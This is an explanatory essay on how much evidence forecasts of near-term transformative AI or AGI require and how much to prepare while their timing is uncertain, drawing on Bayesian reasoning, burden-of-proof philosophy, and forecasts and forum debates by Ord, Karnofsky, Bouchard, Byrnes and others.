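# How Much Evidence Near-Term Transformative AI Requires, and How Much to Prepare While Its Timing Is Uncertain

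## What is in dispute when people argue about how near transformative AI is?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and "strong AI" is a loose name for both. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within two or three years. Researchers in surveys tend to give dates closer to the middle of the century, and some economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can give a useful date for it.

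People who argue about the timing of transformative AI often take an answer to one of three questions as an answer to all three. The first is how probable transformative AI is by a given date. The second is how good the evidence must be before a reasonable person believes a forecast of it. The third is how good the evidence must be before a reasonable person acts on such a forecast, for example by spending money or changing a law.

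Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 15% (an invented figure), so she thinks it probably won't arrive by then. Her ministry needs five years to hire and train people who can inspect advanced AI systems, so a program begun in 2027 would have them ready in 2032. If she waits until AGI looks more likely than not, she may have only a year or two to prepare. The training costs little compared with the harm she thinks could occur without it, so she asks for the budget now, even though she still puts the chance at 15%.

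The philosopher Toby Ord holds much the same combination of views. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, but still urges governments, academics and civil society to do more to guard against an early arrival. By contrast, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years but argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He doesn't oppose all preparation, and has also warned of a serious security incident unless companies and governments raise their safety standards.

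### What is supposed to arrive

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in current use, some about what a system can do and others about what happens to the economy once people use it. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it. Two definitions from opposite ends of the argument show how much the choice matters.

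A demanding definition of AGI requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person does, so a system that needs a million examples to learn what a person can learn from one does not qualify. The system must also match people's reliability, even on tasks they get right 99.999% of the time, as well as their flexibility with unfamiliar problems and the originality of their ideas. Someone who uses this definition can see little progress towards AGI when a language model passes a very hard exam, because the model learned from a vast body of text and the exam did not test how it copes without one.

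Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a different threshold in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He asked when AI could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called such AI PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". The definition does not depend on how the system learns. A system that needs a million examples where a scientist needs one still qualifies if it can process them cheaply and the research goes faster.

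So PASTA could come years before AGI in the demanding sense. Defenders of the demanding standard will reply that it might not, because research consists largely of situations nobody has met before, and a system that handles novelty badly will stall there. This is a real disagreement about how machines and science work. Until someone resolves it, one person can expect PASTA by 2036 and another can deny that AGI will exist by then without contradicting each other.

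In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, since full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. Deployment can hardly explain the whole gap, because they also report that different framings of a single definition move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

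One suggestion is to separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it in products and offices; and it affects productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so past delays between stages may not be a good guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

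The terms are still useful. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain above them. From the valley, they can plan for being "inside the cloud", for example by packing ropes. The idea helps them much less once they are in thin mist and arguing about whether they have reached the cloud. Ord thinks we are already entering the mist. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems count as AGI, though Ord would set the bar a little higher.

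### A timeline is a spread of dates

In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when some defined level of AI arrives. The forecaster assigns some probability to 2027, some to 2028, and so on, and perhaps some to never. The public usually sees only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

Ord uses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to show what a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo is forecasting the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030. He also gives about a 10% chance that it arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. A minister who hears only "four years" will probably think of something between three and five,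 a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

For anyone deciding how to prepare, the information lost by quoting only a median matters most for the early years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100. A far more confident forecaster with the same median might put nearly all the probability within a few years of 2038 and only 1% on the next five years. Both would answer "2038" if asked for a single date, but Ord's chance of transformative AI within five years is 20%, twenty times the other forecaster's.

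Much of the apparent disagreement may come from people describing different parts of a similar probability distribution over arrival dates. Ord, for example, believes both that the world could change completely within a few years and that this will more likely take ten or twenty years than a few. People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to do. In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer accepts many of Ord's points but thinks most people should concentrate on the early dates, partly because an early arrival would be more dangerous and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little.

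### How evidence moves a probability

Two people can look at the same evidence and reasonably come away with different probabilities, because they started from different places. The starting probability, before the evidence under discussion counts for anything, is the prior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins the two, and it is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4:

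posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose it rains one night in five, and a resident wakes to find the street wet. The street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and after 10% of dry ones, when street cleaners have washed it. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, so the odds that it rained rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 69%. In a desert town where it rains one night in a hundred, the same wet street raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of only about 8%. If the cleaners came every night, the street would be wet whether or not it had rained, so the ratio would be 1 and seeing the wet street would not change the resident's estimate.

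Much of the dispute over AI is about either the likelihood ratio or the prior. When skeptics say that impressive test scores would appear whether or not AGI were close, they are claiming a likelihood ratio near 1. When they say that the whole idea is too wild, they are claiming a low prior, which is also how Karnofsky treats that reaction. A founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has a heavy burden of proof, because almost no start-ups become anything like Google. Karnofsky thinks forecasts of transformative AI also need strong evidence before anyone has to believe them, though less than most people's first reaction suggests.

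The odds form also shows why believing and acting can require different amounts of evidence. Suppose someone's prior for AGI by some date is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To think it more likely than not, she needs strong evidence, more than 19 times as probable if AGI is coming by that date as if it is not (a likelihood ratio above 19). But if a precaution is worth taking once the chance reaches 10%, or 1 to 9, a likelihood ratio a little above 2 is enough. That evidence would justify the precaution even though she would still think AGI by that date unlikely. Bayes' rule doesn't set the threshold for acting, which depends on the precaution's drawbacks and what it might prevent.

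### Who holds what

Shared definitions would narrow the argument but not end it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, divide the field into two camps: "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a much looser group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

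Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable. Kurzweil grants that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that each is replaced by one that improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating until human and machine intelligence merge in the 2040s. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is probable. Bostrom argued that it depends on whether current trends continue and whether superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

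Weak skeptics make forecasts but get different answers. Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting growth curves, argues that anything under competition meets limits. On his view, what Kurzweil sees as endless acceleration is the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten. Forecasts based on such curves can predict a plateau too early. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Strong skeptics doubt forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden distrusts long-range predictions of this kind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

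Fisher and Severini find three disagreements behind the four positions, and they think science cannot settle any of them. The first is over whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone would recognise it. The second is over how far ahead it makes sense to predict. The third is over whether new ideas will outpace the bottlenecks that hold innovation back. One estimate that supports the more pessimistic view is that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They argue that a transformationalist has to be right on all three points, and that one who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of all three.

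That burden is heavy for Kurzweil but lighter for someone who claims a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. That person needs each point only to be plausible, and needs progress to last only until a system becomes transformative. Fisher and Severini concede that the weaker arguments are not impossible to make. A skeptic who puts the chance near zero is also making a claim about probability and needs to give reasons for it.

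The dispute is somewhat less philosophical than it once looked, because writers now disagree over how to read the record of AI progress. In November 2026, Naam used data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI falls far short of what influential forecasts projected. A few weeks earlier, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) had scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

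### The dates on offer in late 2026

Published forecasts now run from next year to next century. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gave no definition by which to judge it. Hassabis now points to 2028 or 2029 for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities; in December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Kokotajlo's median is 2030 and Ord's is 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a median of 2050 for AI that, in Lee's summary, beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost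 of a person. The latest date is the researchers' 2116, for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain some of this spread but not all of it, since the earliest date is for one of the most demanding targets, superintelligence.

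## Can a forecast of strong AI be dismissed under Hitchens' razor?

Hitchens' razor is the rule that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." The journalist Christopher Hitchens stated it in his 2007 book *God Is Not Great*, in a passage about miracles and religious faith. Applied to AI, the rule would let a skeptic reject a prediction of AGI by 2030 without showing that AGI is further off, if the people making the prediction have no evidence.

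Hitchens' razor allows a person to disbelieve a forecast that comes with no evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong or that preparing for it would waste money. It also applies to fewer AI forecasts than it first seems to, because many offer evidence, and the disagreement is over how relevant that evidence is to AGI.

### The razor, the teapot and Sagan's standard

Hitchens' rule echoes an old Latin maxim, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur* ("what is freely asserted is freely denied"). Hitchens uses "dismissed" instead of "denied", and someone who dismisses a claim may only be declining to spend time on it, without saying that it is false.

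Bertrand Russell made a related point by imagining a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could prove that the teapot isn't there, but that is no reason to believe it is. Someone who defends a forecast of AGI by saying "you can't prove it won't happen" is treating the lack of disproof as a reason to believe. The newsletter essay *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* accuses people who warn about superintelligence of this mistake.

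Sagan's standard, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain* and the television series *Cosmos*. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had written much the same thing in the early nineteenth century. In terms of odds, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. For example, at prior odds of 1 to 999, the likelihood ratio must exceed 999 before the claim is more likely than not.

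Sagan wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he never said how improbable a claim has to be to count as extraordinary. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, accept the slogan but want criteria for what makes a claim or evidence extraordinary. Without them, a skeptic can call any unwelcome forecast extraordinary and then reject any evidence as not extraordinary enough. In the same passage of *Broca's Brain*, Sagan wrote that people should certainly pursue the extraordinary, so he did not mean the standard as a reason to stop looking.

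Critics of AI forecasts seem to prefer Sagan's rule to Hitchens'. One newsletter essay, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, takes Sagan's slogan as its title and uses it against the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, which is a claim about AI's danger rather than its timing. The preference makes sense because Sagan's rule is for claims that have some evidence but perhaps not enough, while Hitchens' is for claims that have none.

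### Who has to give reasons

Both rules depend on the burden of proof, meaning the obligation to give reasons and some rule for what follows if nobody does. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry side with the skeptics on UFOs, astrology and most other paranormal claims, but they think skeptics and believers alike often invoke the burden of proof as a rhetorical move, simply assigning it to the other side.

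A popular version of the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the "positive" claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject this, partly because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AGI will arrive by 2032" can become "the world will not reach 2033 without AGI." They also point out that the burden sometimes falls on the person making the negative claim. Historians have established that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in the concentration camps, so anyone who denies it has to produce evidence.

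On their account, the burden of proof falls on whoever holds the less plausible view, given what the relevant experts know. Astronomers think it extremely improbable that aliens have traveled here from another star, so the ufologist has to supply the evidence. But the astronomer still can't reject every report automatically, because some amount of evidence could change the conclusion unless the prior is exactly zero, as it is for a self-contradictory claim.

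This test gives no clear answer for AI, because the experts disagree by decades. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that where experts are silent, the burden of proof arguably lies with whoever is making the new or interesting claim. That might count against someone who predicts AGI within three years, but the footnote doesn't cover cases where experts disagree, as AI researchers do.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, are more restrictive. They think it is usually a mistake to ask more of one side than of the other when the aim is to find the truth. Opponents tend to cite criminal trials, where only the prosecution has to prove anything. Dare and Kingsbury reply that a trial is not mainly an attempt to find the truth. In one New Zealand case, the police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search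 had been unreasonable. A court that cared only about whether he had the drug would have kept the evidence and dealt with the police separately.

They say something similar about safety. A handyman comes to clean the gutters of a two-storey house, finds that his ladder is too short, and hears the owner say "use mine". He may reasonably ask for an assurance that the ladder is safe, and it is up to the owner to give him one. The burden comes from the risk of injury if the ladder is wrongly called safe, rather than from the owner having spoken first. Wrongly calling it unsafe would only leave the gutters uncleaned.

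Pigliucci and Boudry make the same distinction in different terms. They call the burden of proof "evidential" when errors in either direction are equally harmful, and "prudential" when they aren't. The burden is prudential for a smoke alarm, since a false alarm is a nuisance and a missed fire can kill. It is evidential for Russell's teapot, because being wrong about the teapot has no consequences either way. The teapot is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should do about AI, where a false alarm and a missed warning would do very different amounts of harm. Pigliucci and Boudry add that a prudential burden still requires some estimate of probability. Someone who worries that mobile phones cause cancer has to ask how plausible it is that such weak radiation could do so. If governments ignored that question, they could end up restricting almost anything.

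Misplacing the burden of proof can delay acceptance of a discovery by years. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, one of eight it turned down out of 67 submissions. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the profession held the bacterial theory to a higher standard than the acid theory. They partly excuse the doctors because the existing drugs were safe and healed most ulcers, whereas the antibiotics had side effects. There was therefore a case for caution about changing the treatment, though not for dismissing the theory.

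Defenders of an established view often have less work to do. Dare and Kingsbury explain that this is because someone has already done the work and the defenders can point to it, not because they have any special privilege. Likewise, a skeptic about AI can cite the body of evidence that AGI is far away, if there is one, but being a skeptic doesn't make up for a lack of evidence.

### Three things people mean by "dismiss"

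Suppose a neighbour tells a family, without giving any reason, that the well they drink from is contaminated. Hitchens' razor entitles them to decline to believe him. But if they tell the whole street that the water is clean, they are making their own claim and need evidence for it, such as a laboratory test or years of drinking the water without falling ill. Their decision whether to keep drinking it depends on what bottled water would cost for the few days a test would take and how ill bad water could make them. They might well buy bottled water even if they think the neighbour is probably wrong.

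People use "dismiss" to mean declining to believe a claim, asserting the opposite, or doing nothing about it. Hitchens' razor supports only the first.

With a forecast, declining to believe leaves a person's probability where it was. Someone who thought AGI by 2032 had a 5% chance, and then hears a stranger predict it with no reasons, still thinks it has about a 5% chance. That isn't the same as thinking that it won't happen. From 5%, a likelihood ratio of 19 would bring her to even odds. To go the other way and reach 0.1%, she would need evidence about 53 times as probable if AGI is *not* coming by then. On these numbers, near-certainty that it won't arrive takes stronger evidence than thinking it as likely as not that it will. (A person who starts much lower than 5% would need less, but then she has to defend the lower starting point.)

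The philosopher Michael Antony made a similar objection to Hitchens and other atheist writers. If people may dismiss any claim that lacks evidence, they may also dismiss the bare assertion that there is no God. The razor cannot be used to decide which of two unsupported claims is true.

Doing nothing also needs justification, because people can sensibly act on a claim they don't believe. Dare and Kingsbury point out that courts do this routinely. A judge presumes a defendant innocent because of what a wrongful conviction would do to him, whether or not she thinks he probably is. Similarly, the official in the earlier example asks for money to train inspectors while putting the chance of AGI by 2032 at 15%.

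Some skeptics carefully separate these questions. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good), criticizes nearly every published argument for short timelines. But its Finnish author supports Finland's policy of keeping vital services running in unforeseen crises, and is happy for it to cover AI, since general preparedness is cheap and helps in many emergencies. The author rejects drastic action aimed specifically at AI, which would need much better evidence.

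### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

In another Forum exchange, a skeptic went beyond disbelief and made a forecast. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), from October 2025, put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Yarrow Bouchard compared this to the chance that Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, would win the US presidency in 2028, and claimed to be more than 95% confident in the estimate. The forecast used a demanding definition of AGI that includes learning as efficiently as a person.

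Bouchard's post argues from evidence, not from the razor, that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not become AGI. Their developers test them on problems that software can grade, which leaves out most intellectual work. One study found that an AI assistant made programmers 19% slower. The models did badly when they had to carry out tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. Readers can check these observations, though they describe the systems of 2025 and newer systems may do better.

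A new approach would therefore have to replace language models. Bouchard addressed that possibility in a few lines of the post, writing that nobody knew what the new approach would be and that, even if someone found it soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to get from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, so he objected to little in the post besides that sentence. He asked why seven years was far too short. In 2018, he said, modern-style language models were the subject of a paper or two, and no AI could pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, language models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a prediction that would have sounded absurd in 2018.

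Bouchard fairly answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example hardly shows that seven years is enough. Byrnes replied that he meant only to show that seven years is not a wild guess, and that he would start at around 50-50. Bouchard was the one making a confident claim, and as far as Byrnes could see, he had given no evidence for that part of his argument.

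Bouchard agreed that the complaint was reasonable and said that the reason was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI". The discussion then turned to how long earlier advances had taken. It took about four decades to get from backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, in 1970 to the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, and 73 years to get from the first work on artificial neurons to the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had said that his own plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Byrnes replied that Wilbur Wright once guessed that powered flight was 50 years away, then achieved it two years later.

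These comparisons are weak, as Bouchard more or less admitted, because the answer depends on when one starts and stops counting. They might justify thinking that a new approach will probably take longer than seven years, but it is much harder to see how they could justify a probability below one in a thousand. Byrnes said he would not have bothered to reply if the figure had been "less than 20%".

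Bouchard then pointed out, correctly, that the 0.1% was for AGI by 2032 overall, and that the post contained no number for the step from new idea to working system. But the overall figure limits that number. The probability of AGI by 2032 is at least the probability that somebody has already had the right idea, multiplied by the probability that the idea, if it exists, leads to AGI by 2032. For the total to stay under 0.1%, the second probability has to be below 1% if the first is 10%, and below 0.2% if the first is 50%.

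When Byrnes suggested that someone might have found the right approach years ago, Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" That is a sensible answer, but it is hard to reconcile with an overall estimate below 0.1%. If nobody knows whether the right idea already exists, nearly all the confidence has to come from the claim that it could not be developed in time, which was the part of the argument that rested on intuition.

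So Byrnes was right about who had to give reasons. The obligation came from the confidence of the claim, and Byrnes would have had the same obligation if he had put AGI by 2032 at 99.9%. Pigliucci and Boudry would call this a "local" burden. In any argument, either side can ask for support for a single step. This is often more useful than arguing about who has the burden overall, because most of the steps may be sound.

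They also disagreed over what the post implied. Byrnes thought most readers would take it to mean that work on the dangers of AI is not urgent. Bouchard denied having said anything about that. He argued, correctly, that how far ahead to prepare is a logically separate question, since it might be right to start now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away. Most readers may still have taken the post the way Byrnes expected.

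### No evidence, or evidence that may not be relevant?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, posted in January 2026, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell claims that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that this is enough to justify precautions. A commenter called fergusq, who works as an AI researcher, replied that the chance in any given decade starts out far below 1% and that there is "little to no evidence" to raise it. Later in the thread, fergusq quoted Sagan's standard and said that the burden of proof lies with the person making the claim.

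Chappell replied that saying there is a credible chance of superintelligence arriving soon needs far less support than saying it will. Fergusq was not persuaded, arguing that superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable and that nobody knows how many breakthroughs it would take.

fergusq accepts that there have been developments in AI but objects that they don't point towards AGI. On this view, most of the ideas behind current systems are decades old, and the transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) is the only major innovation of the past decade. The systems still can't work out which skills they lack and then learn them efficiently. fergusq wrote that everything depends on whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence, and concluded, "In my estimation, it is not."

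David Mathers, another commenter, who does forecasting work on AI, thinks the chance of AGI within a decade is above 1%, but he admitted that he could not prove it to a skeptic. He could not say how he knew that AGI was not more than 20 big advances away. He still thought he had some evidence, because he followed AI progress, knew roughly what was still missing, and had seen how quickly abilities had improved. There was little point in presenting this to fergusq, who already knew nearly all of it.

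Hitchens' razor is no use in a disagreement like the one between fergusq and Mathers. They have the same facts but disagree about the likelihood ratio. According to fergusq, better language models are about as probable whether AGI is near or far away, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind. Mathers thinks they are at least somewhat more probable if AGI is near. Each needs an argument for their view, and fergusq gave one by naming an ability that current systems lack.

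They also disagreed about whether the claim is extraordinary. Mathers distinguished AGI from things like ESP and crystal healing, which he thinks conflict fairly directly with a scientific view of the world. AGI breaks no known law of physics, and some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build it. He compared it to aviation, which went from almost nothing in 1900 to jet travel by 1960. None of this shows that AGI is near, but it does suggest that Russell's teapot is the wrong comparison, since nobody has a plan for putting a teapot into orbit around the sun.

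Skeptics sometimes conclude that there is "no evidence" because they use the word "evidence" more strictly than other people do. In a clarification added to the post, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* defines "evidence" as the kind that supports evidence-based policy, as opposed to opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. Results should have stood up to wide scrutiny and replication. That standard is reasonable for passing an expensive law, but very few claims about the date of any future invention could meet it, and Bouchard's 0.1% doesn't. If the razor applied to everything short of replicated science, people could use it to dismiss both the forecast and its denial, and they still wouldn't know when AGI will arrive.

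The post is more persuasive when it examines particular kinds of argument. One kind is the story, such as *AI 2027*, which describes the next few years in detail. A detailed story can seem probable because each event leads naturally to the next, but another writer could tell an equally smooth one with a different ending. Another kind is the homemade forecasting model. The author compares these models to the budgets that city politicians produce for a new railway, where supporters and opponents can each get the answer they want by adjusting their estimate of how many drivers will switch to the train. If a forecast depends on a made-up number, a reader can reasonably set that number aside without proving it wrong.

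The author's third complaint is "evidence mismatch", which means using evidence for one thing as if it were evidence for another. For example, software can automatically check whether code works, which makes programming unusually easy to train AI on, so fast progress in programming may be weak evidence of progress in jobs where answers are harder to check. This is a good objection to many forecasts, but it is about whether the evidence is relevant, so it assumes that there is some evidence.

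Besides criticizing the evidence that AGI is close, skeptics can name something people ought to be seeing if it were, and point out that nobody is seeing it. Pigliucci and Boudry explain that missing evidence counts more heavily against a claim the more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true. If alien spacecraft had been landing regularly for decades, somebody would have a good photograph by now, so the lack of one counts heavily against the idea. Gaps in the fossil record count for little against evolution, because fossils form so rarely that biologists expect gaps.

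Bouchard argued that if AI could really do people's intellectual work, it should be replacing workers or making them more productive, and in 2025 he saw very little sign of that. This is good evidence that the systems of 2025 were not AGI, but weaker evidence that AGI won't arrive by 2032, because a technology could have modest effects on the economy seven years before it matches human workers. To strengthen the argument, a skeptic would have to explain why large effects should show up that early. One possible reason is that companies would adopt each partial improvement as it came.

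### Cheap claims from people with something to gain

A skeptic's best reason for impatience is that predictions are much easier to make than to check. Anyone can announce a date for AGI without defining the term, and a researcher could need weeks to work out whether the prediction has any merit. Pigliucci and Boudry describe the same problem in arguments about UFOs. Believers can produce new sightings faster than anyone can investigate them, so a skeptic who agrees to explain every one is playing a "mug's game", and she is entitled to leave some unexplained.

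Hitchens' razor is most useful as a rule about how to spend one's time. A skeptic can ignore a predicted date for strong AI that comes with no definition of the term and no reasons, and wait for a forecast that has both, but this doesn't show that the date is wrong.

Skeptics also object to who is making the predictions. Hitchens thought his rule applied even more strongly when the evidence eventually offered for a claim was "shoddy and self-interested". In a comment on Chappell's post, fergusq argued that AI companies have a very strong incentive to say that AGI is close. OpenAI could go bankrupt if it doesn't deliver, and Microsoft's or Google's share price might crash if the company admitted that AGI wasn't coming. No chief executive would therefore say so in public, even if he believed it.

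If fergusq is right, an AI company's chief executive would predict that AGI was near whether or not it was, so the prediction gives the public no evidence that it is. Pigliucci and Boudry agree that a conflict of interest is usually a good reason to distrust a witness. They add that a person who alleges bias has to support the allegation, as critics of climate science failed to do when they claimed that researchers were protecting their funding. The allegation is easy to support against AI companies because their commercial interest is well known.

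Mathers accepted that the companies would lie to some degree and might fool themselves, but he still gave their predictions some weight. He argued that a company that promises too much eventually loses credibility, and that investors with serious money at stake have so far kept funding these companies. Fergusq answered that investors often don't understand the technology, and gave the example of a Swedish start-up valued at $6.6 billion whose only product, according to fergusq, runs on other companies' language models. Fergusq seems right on this point. People invest because they expect AI to make money, or expect to sell their shares to someone who does, and neither of those requires AGI.

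Even so, distrust of the companies only rules out evidence that depends on their word. If outsiders can test a system themselves, the results are no less true because they help the company's share price. Nor does that distrust discredit forecasts by people with little money at stake. Mathers mentioned Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field. Fergusq wanted to see their evidence before giving their opinions any weight, which is fair, but that is a different objection from saying they have something to sell.

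Careful skepticism usually involves reading the other side's arguments closely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He goes through the main philosophical defences of this hypothesis, rather than simply dismissing it for lack of evidence, and argues that they depend on inadequately supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, readers have good reason not to believe the hypothesis, but they would need other arguments to conclude that it is false or that a less explosive kind of AGI is far away.

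It may be fair to demand more evidence from AI companies than from anyone else. Dare and Kingsbury allow an unequal burden of proof, even in a search for the truth, when it helps to bring the truth out. They give the example of income tax. In most countries the taxpayer has to prove what she earned, because she has the records and the tax office doesn't. Similarly, AI companies know how their unreleased systems perform, and outsiders mostly don't. A company that says AGI is two years away could reasonably be required to show the results that convinced it. An outside skeptic who thinks it is 20 years away has no private results to disclose, but she still has to give reasons.

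## How likely is strong AI before the evidence from current systems is counted?

People who argue about the evidence for AGI often start from very different priors. In the Effective Altruism Forum threads, fergusq started with a chance of superintelligence far below 1% in any given decade, while Byrnes started with about a 50% chance of getting from the right idea to AGI in seven years. Nobody has built strong AI, so neither could look up how often it happens. The most thorough attempt to work out a prior, from 2021, gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Starting from 8%, it takes strong evidence to confidently forecast AGI within a few years or to confidently rule it out.

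### When a forecast sounds too wild

Karnofsky thinks that when people call a forecast "too wild", they have usually noticed a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely, even if that view leaves a lot out. For example, someone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to explain why it has lasted for hundreds of years.

He tested his own forecasts this way. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15–30% chance that this century is, in one sense or another, the most important in history.

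The objection that had troubled him most was that there are a great many centuries and only one can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on which ancestors count as human. If their future is about as long as their past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that this is the most important one starts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance starts below 1 in 10 million.

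Karnofsky replied that this century isn't a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the earliest, which makes it more plausible that their time is unusually important. He thought it reasonable to expect a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization to begin in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning in the next 100. Either way, each century has about 1 chance in 1,000. His own estimate of 15–30% is still 150 to 300 times higher, and he accepted that he needed other evidence to make up the difference. Some of that evidence has nothing to do with AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about 80 more centuries.

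This objection applies to a bigger claim than the claim that AI will be transformative. A change as large as the industrial revolution would count as transformative even if a larger one came later. Agriculture and industry are the two changes of that size in roughly 100 centuries, so a crude count gives about a 2% chance per century.

Economic growth gives another reason to doubt that strong AI is close. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and PASTA could push that to 100% or more. If such a jump were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in the richest countries it isn't. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he points out that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole, and one model that extends the acceleration reaches explosive growth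 between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't put much weight on those dates, partly because the model fits the industrial revolution badly.

A commenter on the essay raised a harder problem. The world economy was growing about 6% a year in the mid-1960s, but only about 3% a year by the time it had doubled three more times. Earlier in history, a few doublings had generally brought faster growth. Karnofsky agreed that this matters, and said the long-run record makes explosive growth plausible but doesn't strongly imply it. That seems right, and it means the record is little help in estimating a date.

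Karnofsky cites a review of old forecasts that found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. One long period of overconfidence gives less reason for doubt than there would be if technologists had always thought AI was just around the corner, as some people say.

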